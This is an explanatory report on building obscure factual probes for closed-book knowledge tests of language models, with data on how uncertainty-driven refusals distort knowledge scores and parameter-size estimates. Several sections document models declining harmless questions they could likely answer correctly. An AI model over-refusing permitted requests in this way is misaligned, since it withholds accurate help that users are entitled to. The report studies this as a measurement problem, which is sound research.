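# Writing obscure factual questions that a cautious language model will still answer

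## What does it mean to probe a model's knowledge, and why does a refusal spoil the measurement?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next fragment, over and over. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts using an enormous body of text. Some of the facts in that text end up in the parameters in usable form, so a model with no internet connection can still name the capital of Norway. Knowledge probing tries to measure how many facts a model holds in this way. The tester asks short factual questions, called probes, with search and every other tool switched off (the "closed-book" format), and marks each reply against a reference answer.

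Probes differ in difficulty largely because some facts appear in text far more often than others. Any big collection of English text states many times that Oslo is the capital of Norway, but very little of it mentions Tadekho Hill, let alone that the hill is in Canada. Li (2026) includes both facts in the 1,400 probes of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the first in the easiest of seven groups and the second in the hardest. Rare facts are called "long-tail" because a graph of facts sorted by how often they appear in text has a short, tall head and a long, low tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the literature has no single agreed definition, and they extend the term to low-resource languages and undocumented craft skills. Here, the term refers more narrowly to facts that few of the documents in a model's training data state.

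The simplest reason to measure a model's knowledge is to compare it with other models. Two models may write and reason equally well while one has much less factual knowledge. Li reports that in April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised researchers and systems on which GPT-5.5 hesitated, and that GPT-5.5 recognised more than Claude Opus 4.7. Repeating the same questions at each release also lets a tester track a model family, or the whole field, over time. For three years, Li and a few colleagues have asked new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognised the contest but made up the names of its challenges, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

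The more ambitious use is to estimate the size of closed models, whose developers do not publish parameter counts. Outsiders usually infer size from the price and speed of the service, but Li puts the uncertainty of that method at a factor of two or more, since hardware and serving software affect both. Li ran the probes on 93 models of known size, fitted a line to their scores, and used it to estimate a closed model's size from its score. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The estimates are coarse, with a 90% interval of roughly a factor of three in either direction. They also come from a single-author preprint that Li produced largely through a coding agent.

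### Why rare facts bear on size

A model that can add does not need to store the sum of 417 and 268. One procedure covers endless cases, and better training can pack the procedure into fewer parameters. No procedure yields the year in which the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810). Li works through the information content of such a fact: general knowledge narrows a founding year to perhaps 500 candidates, and picking one of 500 takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Those bits have to sit somewhere in the parameters. If a model has *F* facts of *b* bits each, and a parameter can hold at most *c* bits, then the number of parameters *N* must satisfy

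*N* ≥ *F* × *b* / *c*.

A billion founding years would take 9 billion bits to store, so a model would need at least 4.5 billion parameters if *c* is 2, or 2.5 billion if *c* is 3.6.

Those two values are the usual published ones. The lower comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (Yuanzhi Li, not the author of the probes). They generated biographies of imaginary people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, trained models from scratch on the text, and calculated the fewest bits that could account for what each model had learned. Because they drew the details at random, they knew how much information the data contained. The result was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no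 patterns to learn, so the models could improve only by memorising. They measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Neither number is universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. In the most recent check, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the larger dataset sizes, counting every parameter. They dispute that the parameter count must grow in proportion to the number of facts, but only for parameters outside the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each item in the model's vocabulary. In their set-up, every entity was its own vocabulary item and the table made up 99% of the largest model, so the total parameter count still grew roughly in proportion to the information stored. Their models were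 also tiny, with fewer than 5,000 parameters outside the table.

For long-tail facts, the bigger worry is repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter only when training presented each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit at 100 presentations. When they mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, capacity for the useful facts at 100 presentations dropped by a factor of 20. Real training data contains plenty of useless text and, by definition, seldom repeats long-tail facts. So the inequality gives a lower bound on model size, probably a very low one. It explains why knowledge should increase with size, but converting a score to a size requires data from models whose size is public.

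Li offers one empirical check on the idea that rare facts do not compress. Across 100 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), newer ones scored no better than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that relies on reasoning, the gain at fixed size was about 2 points a month across 30 models. We would expect this pattern if reasoning compresses and rare facts don't. But if newer models also decline more questions, their scores fall for a reason unrelated to storage, and the flat trend could mask a real gain.

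### What a single score mixes together

A model answers a probe correctly only if its parameters contain the fact, the particular question elicits it, and the model states it rather than refusing. A closed-book score records only whether all three conditions were met.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four plain questions, two in each direction. For example, one direction asks which club hosted the first concert by Oasis, and the other asks which band played its first concert at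 that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, yet failed to recall 25–33% without "thinking" (generating intermediate reasoning before the answer). Storage rates for popular and long-tail facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly.

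Some of that gap comes from a strict standard, since a fact counted as known only if the model succeeded on all four questions, and models do worse on the reversed ones. Developers are also especially likely to train on Wikipedia, whereas a fact about a hill that hardly any document mentions may be missing from the model. Still, the result shows that a closed-book score measures what a model can recall under one prompt, which may be much less than its parameters hold.

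Calderon and colleagues mostly kept models' willingness to answer from affecting their results by instructing the models to reply with an answer only and by not grading replies that attempted none. Other testers can't ignore willingness. After the main training run, developers train a model further on feedback about its replies, and Badhe and colleagues describe how this stage teaches models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions to avoid the penalty for being wrong. Often that is what the developer wants. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark of short factual questions, describes the ideal model as one that gets as many right as it can and does not attempt those it is not confident about. This report calls a model with this tendency cautious. Caution is good for users, but it makes a model's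 knowledge harder to measure, because "I don't know" looks the same whether the fact is absent or the model is merely unsure of it. Li concedes that whether a refusing model still has the fact is "not directly measurable".

Here, "refusal" means any reply to a probe that gives no answer, and the refusals of interest are those caused by uncertainty. In AI safety, the word usually refers to a model declining a harmful request, such as one for help building a weapon. Asking where Tadekho Hill is poses no such danger. In practice the two kinds of refusal can overlap. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that heavy instruction tuning makes models extend their safety refusals to obscure, harmless questions.

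The grading instructions of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, also cover hedged replies. A reply that expresses doubt but settles on one answer counts as an attempt, and the grader grades that answer. A reply that offers several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted.

### Two models with the same knowledge

With attempts defined, the share of probes that a model gets right splits into two factors:

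share correct = attempt rate × accuracy on attempts.

The attempt rate is the share of probes that get an answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on attempts is the share of those answers that are right. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, lists it among SimpleQA's measures as "correct given attempted". Multiplying the two gives the share of all probes answered correctly, but this product does not isolate knowledge, because a model's willingness to answer affects both factors. A model that stops answering when it is unsure lowers its attempt rate and, if those answers would have been wrong more often than the rest, raises its accuracy on attempts.

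Suppose two hypothetical models are given the same 100 probes. Both know the same 60 answers, meaning that they would get them right, and not by luck, if they had to answer. Model A answers every probe. Model B is cautious and declines 55, including 17 whose answers it knows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 43 |
| Wrong | 40 | 2 |
| Declined, fact known | 0 | 17 |
| Declined, fact not known | 0 | 38 |
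| Attempt rate | 100% | 45% |
| Accuracy on attempts | 60% | 96% |
| Share correct | 60% | 43% |

A and B know the same things by construction, but A looks much more knowledgeable on raw score, and B looks more knowledgeable by an even wider margin on accuracy on attempts. The tester cannot directly detect either error, because the tester sees only the total of the two "declined" rows, 55. Judging from the replies alone, B might know anywhere from 43 to 98 of the facts. The error would also carry over into an estimate of size, since a gap of 17 points on Li's line corresponds to nearly a twelvefold difference in parameters.

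Real models can differ in willingness to answer by about this much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Their raw scores are almost level, but of the questions they attempted, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. We can't tell from these figures which model knows more, because the newer one might have known many of the answers it withheld or hardly any.

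Useful probes ask about facts that some strong models know and others don't. In the easiest of Li's seven groups, a tenfold increase in model size adds only about 7 points, since nearly every model already gets those probes right. It adds about 30 points in the fourth group but only about 2 in the hardest, where the typical model gets around 8% right and Li thinks part of even that is guesswork. Models are likely to be unsure of the facts that separate them, so a cautious model will decline many of the useful probes. Choosing more common facts reduces refusals, but it also removes much of the difference between models.

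## How often do cautious models decline obscure questions, and why?

Li sorts the probes into seven tiers, from T1 (universally known) to T7 (extremely obscure). Caution lowers scores most around T5, which includes the founding year of Eliot, Maine. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the T5 probes, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. The total score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. On Li's line, a gap that wide would imply that the newer model has less than a twentieth of the older one's parameters.

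Anthropic's larger Opus models followed the same pattern over three releases. Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, Opus 4.7 67.6% and Opus 4.8 61.9%, while refusals on T5 rose from about 16% to 36% and then 55%. The size estimates fell accordingly, from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 538 billion and then 236 billion. Li does not believe the models shrank, and treats the estimates for models that refuse a lot as lower bounds.

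Li publishes the share of each tier that a model got right and the share it got wrong. Most of the refusal rates here are the remainder, which is roughly the share the model declined. It runs slightly high because a vague answer about a researcher earns only half a point. The distortion is probably small, since the remainder for GPT-4.1, which almost never declines, is at most 2% in any tier. The table gives refusal rates in percent from Li's July 2026 results. Its second-to-last column gives the share of misses (probes the model did not get right) on T5 to T7 that were wrong answers.

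| Model | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 | Wrong answers as % of misses | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 4 | 15 | 44 | 67 | 28 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 39 | 85 | 95 | 92 | 4 | 51.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 57 | 76 | 26 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 38 | 62 | 36 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 70 | 78 | 14 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 16 | 55 | 80 | 85 | 9 | 61.9 |
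| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 25 | 60 | 31 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 98 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 30 | 73 | 90 | 90 | 4 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 52 | 39 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 91 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 97 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 46.5 |

On T1 and T2, none of these models declined more than about 1% of the probes. Sonnet 5 declined far less than Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.5 declined almost no probes outside T7, so refusals have not risen steadily with each generation.

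A low refusal rate can also mean that the model could answer the questions correctly. Fable 5 declined only 4% of T5, but it got 91% right. T7 is a better test of caution because no model can answer much of it correctly. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each got about 20% of T7 right, but Fable 5 declined 60% and got 20% wrong, while GPT-5.5 declined 8% and got 72% wrong.

The results only partly support Li's description of the split between wrong answers and refusals as a stable signature of the developer. Every Claude model tested declined more often than it answered wrongly on the T5 to T7 probes it missed. But OpenAI's models vary widely, with wrong answers making up 98% of GPT-4.1's misses and 4% of GPT-5 mini's. Google's models range from 99% for Gemma 3 27B to about 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester therefore can't safely guess a model's attempt rate from its developer alone.

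### Do the refusals hide knowledge?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 77% of the T5 probes right and 8% wrong, so about nine in ten of its answers were correct. Li writes that it was "bluffing" on the T5 probes that Sonnet 4 declined, but that word doesn't fit these results well. Because Sonnet 4 declined so many more probes, it gave 7 fewer wrong answers and 62 fewer right ones per 100. Either Sonnet 4 could have answered most of those 62 correctly and declined anyway, or it lacked the facts.

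Models of known size offer some evidence that refusals can hide much of what a model can recall. Hermes 3, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters, but Li's line puts it at 22 billion because it got only 7% of T5 right and declined nearly all the rest. Llama 3.3, a related model with 70 billion parameters, got 30% right. It would be odd if the much larger model could recall only a quarter as many of these facts. Fine-tuning can damage recall as well as willingness to answer, but when a model declines about 93% of a tier, there is little evidence of what it can recall. Li excluded "pathological" refusers from the 93 models used for calibration.

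When Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran with thinking switched on, its share of right answers on T5 fell from 77% to 48% and its refusals rose from 15% to about 50%. Thinking doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model must have declined many questions that it could answer in its ordinary mode.

None of this shows that Sonnet 4 learned the facts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, or that Opus 4.8 learned those that Opus 4.6 did. To show that, we would need to know how much of their training the models share, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. Li looks for indirect evidence in their mistakes. When two models both get a rare fact wrong, variants that share parameters give the same wrong answer on 30–55% of the probes, while models from different developers almost never do. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave the same wrong answer on none of 15 such probes. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if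 Opus 4.7 came from a substantially new training run, in which it could have learned different facts.

Newer models sometimes do know less. GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo as OpenAI's cheap model, and both declined about 27% of T5 questions, but the share answered correctly fell from 48% to 25%. Extra refusals can't explain that drop; a likely explanation is that GPT-4o mini is a smaller model. For the Claude models, Li concludes only that the earlier generation's answers make hidden knowledge plausible, without proving it.

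### Equal scores with unequal refusals

Much smaller models show a contrast like the one between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on T7. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions about random entries in Wikidata, an open database of facts. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three named details, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. A small language model first picks out the refusals. A program then compares every other reply with a reference description of the subject, and counts the reply as a hallucination if the two are not similar enough. The benchmark then checks the three details in the replies that pass. Each model completed ten runs of 150 questions.

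Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the description on 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined 31.2% and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma declined only 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. Among the questions each model attempted, Llama hallucinated on 43.6% and Gemma on 60.2%, so refusals don't account for the whole difference in hallucination.

Robertson and colleagues conclude from the equal match rates that the two models have equal breadth of knowledge, but if Llama knew even a few of the subjects it declined, it knows more than Gemma. Gemma's match rate may also overstate its knowledge, because a model that attempts nearly every question will sometimes match a description by writing something generic. The question usually gives the type of thing it asks about, which makes a generic match easier, and the similarity check agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. The comparison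 is good evidence that caution lowers the hallucination rate at a given match rate, but weak evidence about which model knows more.

The other refusal rates in the benchmark partly agree with Li's. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini each declined about half the questions, and GPT-4.1 declined 0.3%. But a model's refusal rate depends on the set of questions. gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, declined 56% of the benchmark's questions but only about 4% of Li's T5, where it got 89% wrong. Llama-3.1-8B declined 31% of the benchmark's questions and about 94% of T5. gpt-oss-20b may have declined fewer T5 questions because it is easier to guess a single year than to invent 200 words about a stranger. One possible explanation for Llama's opposite pattern is that about half of the T5 probes ask about a computer scientist and end by telling the model to say so if it doesn't know who the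 person is.

### Answering as a threshold

Suppose that for each question a model has a best candidate answer and an estimate *p* of the chance that the answer is right. The simplest account of caution is that the model answers when *p* is above a threshold *t* and declines otherwise. On this account, two models with the same knowledge can score differently because their thresholds differ.

In a hypothetical set of 100 probes, the model's candidate answer has a 95% chance of being right on 40, a 60% chance on 30, and a 10% chance on the other 30. If the model's estimates of these chances are accurate, the expected results are as follows.

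| Threshold *t* | Declined | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 41 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Raising *t* from 0 to 0.5 prevents 27 wrong answers and loses 3 right ones, which almost any user would accept. Raising it further to 0.8 prevents another 12 wrong answers but loses another 18 right ones. A user who asks about drug doses might still accept that, but a tester who wants to know what the model has stored has now lost a third of the right answers.

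A cautious model loses correct answers mainly on facts it holds with middling confidence. Its confidence in common facts is far above any reasonable threshold for answering, and it knows few of the most obscure facts, so declining those questions loses little. The Opus results roughly fit this pattern. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the share of correct answers fell by 5 points on T3, 15 on T4, 36 on T5, 20 on T6 and 5 on T7.

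What sets *t*? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, put much of the blame on grading. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that answers then expects to earn

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

and a model that declines earns 0. Any guess with some chance of being right is worth making, so the best threshold is 0. Developers who train and select models to do well on such benchmarks therefore teach them to guess. A penalty for wrong answers makes a higher threshold pay. Training on feedback after the main run can also raise *t* directly.

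Li's scoring also awards no points for a refusal and deducts none for a wrong answer, so a model trying to maximise its score would never decline a probe. Models decline anyway, because training has largely fixed their behaviour before the test and Li's general instructions ask only for direct, concise answers. Changing the marking scheme afterwards changes the score but not the replies.

### Does the threshold account fit the results?

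If the later versions of Opus differed only in having a higher *t*, accuracy on attempts should have risen. It did on T6, from about 53% for Opus 4.6 to 65% for Opus 4.8. On T5, however, it stayed at 91–92% across all three versions even though the attempt rate fell from 84% to 45%. The same happened with the Sonnet models on T4, where the attempt rate fell from 96% to 61% while accuracy on attempts went from 91% to 92%.

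A single threshold on a good estimate of *p* doesn't seem to explain these numbers. Per 100 probes on T5, Opus 4.8 gave 36 fewer right answers than Opus 4.6 and only 3 fewer wrong ones. If the two models hold the same facts, the newer one withheld answers that would have been right about 92% of the time. A model with accurate estimates would do that only if its threshold were above 0.92. Yet about a third of the answers Opus 4.8 gave on T6 were wrong. This is partly because Li placed a probe in T6 only if strong models had failed it, and even a model that is accurate overall will often get such probes wrong. Some of the remaining errors on T5 may also come from faulty reference answers, and more caution would not remove those errors. Still, the gap looks too large for these effects to explain.

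Opus 4.8 may have lost some of the facts, in which case it was right to decline. Or its refusals may depend on a signal that only loosely tracks whether it can answer the question. The replies alone don't show which explanation is correct, but researchers have looked for such a signal inside other models.

### The choice inside the model

Before a language model begins a reply, it scores every fragment in its vocabulary as a possible opening. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used these scores to measure how strongly a model leans towards answering. They took the highest score among fragments that open refusals such as "Don't know" or "Unsure" and subtracted it from the highest score among all other fragments. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin correctly predicted what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

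The team tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Each set mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones: open questions that have no definite answer, reading passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with one supporting document removed. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Although the models usually distinguished the two, they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

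Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every MLP block, the two kinds of component in each layer of these models, to find which ones were responsible. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued training in two separate runs, one pushing every gate open and the other pushing every gate closed. Components whose gates stayed shut despite the pressure to open promote refusal, and those whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close promote answering.

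In the median model, 5.2% of components promoted either answering or refusal. The answering components tended to act in earlier layers, and the refusal components acted later, often too weakly to reverse the model's existing lean toward answering. Amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but amplifying the refusal components even a thousandfold did little to stop the models from answering unanswerable ones.

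The team trained a small classifier on the activity of these components. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own margin at deciding when to answer, and it cut unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5. So these models contain information about whether they should answer that they don't fully use, which could lead them to refuse questions they would have got right.

The experiment doesn't settle the matter for obscure facts. The question of which country Tadekho Hill is in has an answer, and the only uncertainty is whether the model has stored it. In two of the experiment's three sets, the answer depended on text supplied with the question, so the models hardly needed stored knowledge. The models were also far smaller than Opus or GPT-5.5.

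### Recognising the name

Other research has looked at whether the model recognises the name in the question, which is much closer to the signal that matters for probes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for details about athletes, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate patterns, to look for patterns that distinguished known names from unknown ones.

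Researchers found patterns in the model that distinguished known from unknown subjects across all four subject types. Boosting the "unknown" pattern while the model was answering made it decline questions about subjects it knew, and boosting the "known" pattern made it invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. So recognizing a subject helps cause the model to answer.

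Ferrando and colleagues also found the patterns in the base model, before any chat training, and the same patterns controlled refusals in the chat version. Training the model to decline questions it can't answer seems to have connected refusals to a familiarity signal that already existed. The "unknown" pattern also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a subject's details to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. When this happens, the model may partly lose access to the fact as well as become less likely to state it.

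In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Tracing how the model's internal features influenced one another suggested that "can't answer" features are active by default when someone asks the assistant a question, and that features for familiar names switch them off. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model made up a sport for him.

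Refusal may not be the default in every model. The evidence for it comes from a handful of prompts to one model, and the researchers caution that their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Gemma 3 27B declined virtually none of Li's probes while getting about 90% of T6 and T7 wrong, so if it does refuse by default, almost any question overrides that default. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite order in their ten models, which leaned towards answering early on and corrected this later. The studies used different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. There is better support for the narrower claim that recognising a name pushes a model towards answering and failing to recognise it pushes the model towards refusal.

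### Familiar subject, unknown fact

Recognising a name is a poor guide to whether a model can supply a particular fact about it. In the experiment on Gemma 2, a subject counted as "known" if the model got at least two details right, however it did on the rest. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Their explanation is that the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't produce a paper of his. About a quarter of Li's probes carry a similar risk, because they ask for a computer scientist's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author.

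*KGHaluBench* separates the two kinds of knowledge on a larger scale. Excluding refusals, 55% of replies from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were about the wrong thing altogether, compared with 12% from the larger proprietary models. Errors in the three requested details fell much less, by about 25 points, and roughly 40% of the larger models' replies contained exactly one wrong detail. GPT-5 declined only 10% of the questions, but it missed 24% of the details even when it had identified the subject. The benchmark counts omitted details as errors, so the model may have left some of these out rather than got them wrong. Even so, a strong model that recognises the subject usually answers and gets part of the answer wrong.

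Li finds the same gap when questions ask for either the name of a thing or the year it began. For subjects with articles in 1 to 5 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 30% of the names right and 26% of the years. For subjects with articles in 16 or more editions, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. Wrong answers are also common for years, at 37–47%, compared with under 1% for capitals. This is surely partly because any four-digit number looks plausible, but familiarity with the subject would also make wrong answers more likely.

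A cautious model is likely to attempt a question about a little-known fact if the subject is well known, so its errors will be visible. If it barely recognises the subject's name, it is likely to decline even when it has stored the fact. Questions about such subjects will therefore leave the tester with more refusals that don't show whether the model has the fact.

Names also affect the results. Li found that models correctly identified 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% of those with unusual names, after controlling for citations. A name shared by many people is hard to tie to one person's work, so a model may decline a question only because the name is ambiguous, even if it has learned the fact.

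## How can the obscurity of a fact be measured and set in advance?

To write questions that separate strong models, a tester needs some idea of how obscure each fact is before running the test. One option is to use a proxy for how often the fact appears in training text, such as the number of people who read the Wikipedia article about its subject. Another is to ask a few models of different sizes and see which ones answer correctly. Li used proxies to find candidate questions and models' answers to sort them.

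### Stand-ins for frequency

The most direct measure of a fact's obscurity is the number of relevant documents in a model's training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, credit Kandpal and colleagues (2023) with showing that accuracy on a question correlates strongly with this number. Few developers let outsiders search the training text, so other question sets have relied on public signs of popularity. PopQA, by Mallen and colleagues (2023), used Wikipedia page views, and its results suggested that models' memory is reliable only for popular subjects. Head-to-Tail, by Sun and colleagues, sorted subjects into popularity groups, and models did worse on the less popular ones.

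Li checked how well such stand-ins predict recognition, the share of models that get a probe right. For 345 computer scientists, citations correlated with recognition at 0.575, where 1 is a perfect match. For 557 facts from Wikidata, the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the subject correlated at 0.50. Page views of the English article had the highest correlation, at 0.77, but Li had them for only 78 probes. In a regression on those 78, the number of language editions added nothing to the prediction from page views.

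Citation counts are more useful for ruling out high recognition than for predicting it. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, but many with more than 10,000 had a rate below 25%. (A few of those high counts were wrong because the citation index had merged people who share a name.) Having created a widely used piece of software often raises a researcher's recognition rate. Researchers whose tool had its own Wikipedia page, or at least 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, had recognition rates of 86% or more regardless of their citation count. Others with similar citation counts averaged 34%.

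Li concludes that the relevant measure is the number of training documents that state the fact and attach it to the right name, which he calls "effective mention frequency". A subject's fame helps only to the extent that documents about the subject also mention the fact. For example, tutorials and manuals for a popular program can repeat its author's name many times.

This reading is plausible, but Li infers the quantity from cases where the stand-ins fail and never measures it. Recognition also counts a refusal as a miss. A familiar name makes a cautious model more willing to answer, so some of the correlation with page views could come from willingness rather than knowledge.

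### Topic frequency and model size

Smith and colleagues' experiment largely avoids that problem. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without commentary. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested, so refusals can't have affected the results much. An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. They multiplied the two results to get a quality score between 0 and 1. As a stand-in for frequency, they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications. This ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas.

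For 16 open-weight models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Dividing 0.46 by 1.48 gives about 0.31, and 10 to the power 0.31 is about 2. So ten times as many works on a topic improves recall about as much as doubling the model's size.

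The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18%. Much of the remainder must come from differences in training, since models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 in quality.

The real references that models produced show a similar pattern, with larger models naming less-cited work. The median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

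The formula's main limitation for probe writers is that it ranks topics, not facts. A model that can choose any ten papers on climate change will probably name famous ones, so its score is weak evidence about an obscure paper on the same topic. The study is also correlational and covers only scholarly references. One of its authors co-founded the checking service, but the other four validated it and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real. Still, because the models hardly ever declined, the result is better evidence than Li's correlations that frequency affects recall itself.

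### Rare pages can contain well-known facts

A tester could also skip popularity measures and take facts from text that models have probably seen little of. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark ElephantBench this way in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Developers commonly discard web pages that score badly on a quality filter before training. Pan and colleagues kept the discarded pages, reasoning that developers are less likely to give the facts on them extra weight in training.

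They then used a language model to find pairs of pages that disagree about the same fact. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two questions for each of 4,127 such conflicts, 8,254 in total. A web-search agent looked for independent, authoritative support for both answers, and human reviewers made the final selection of 1,094 questions.

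On ElephantBench, a model gets full marks for giving both accounts, partial marks for giving one, and fails if it gives neither or adds a wrong answer. The three strongest of the 32 models, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, gave both accounts on only 50–52% of the questions but failed on only 2.2–2.7%. GPT-5.5 missed about 80% of Li's T7 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 5.4% of ElephantBench, and since a refusal counts as a failure, it declined at most 5.4%. It declined 55% of Li's T5 questions, although thinking was switched off for that test.

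So most of these facts aren't obscure to strong models, even though they come from pages that a filter would discard. A poor page can still contain a well-known fact, such as when Mother Teresa was born. The checks also made better-known facts more likely to be included, because both answers needed support from a source such as Wikipedia. A model also passes if it gives either of two accepted answers. The questions do separate small models. Qwen3.5 2B, which has 2 billion parameters, failed on 81% of the questions.

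ElephantBench is more useful as evidence for Li's idea of mention frequency. For each account, Pan and colleagues counted the supporting pages in their collection. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher, models gave both accounts about 15 points more often. When the more common account had more support, outright failures fell by about 10 points. Counting the pages that make a particular claim is much closer to Li's idea than measuring the popularity of a subject, but the collection is only a stand-in for the models' training data.

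### Using models to set the difficulty

Li's second step looks at which models can answer and ignores frequency. He chose six landmark models. Four are from Alibaba: Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 235B, where the last number is the parameter count in billions. The other two are Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has about a trillion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is undisclosed.

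Each candidate question goes to all six models. T1 holds the questions that the smallest model gets right, T2 holds those that it misses and the next one up gets right, and so on up to T6, which holds those that only Gemini 3.1 Pro gets right. T7 holds those that all six miss. The founding year of Eliot, Maine, is in T5 because Kimi K2.5 gave the correct year and Qwen3 235B didn't.

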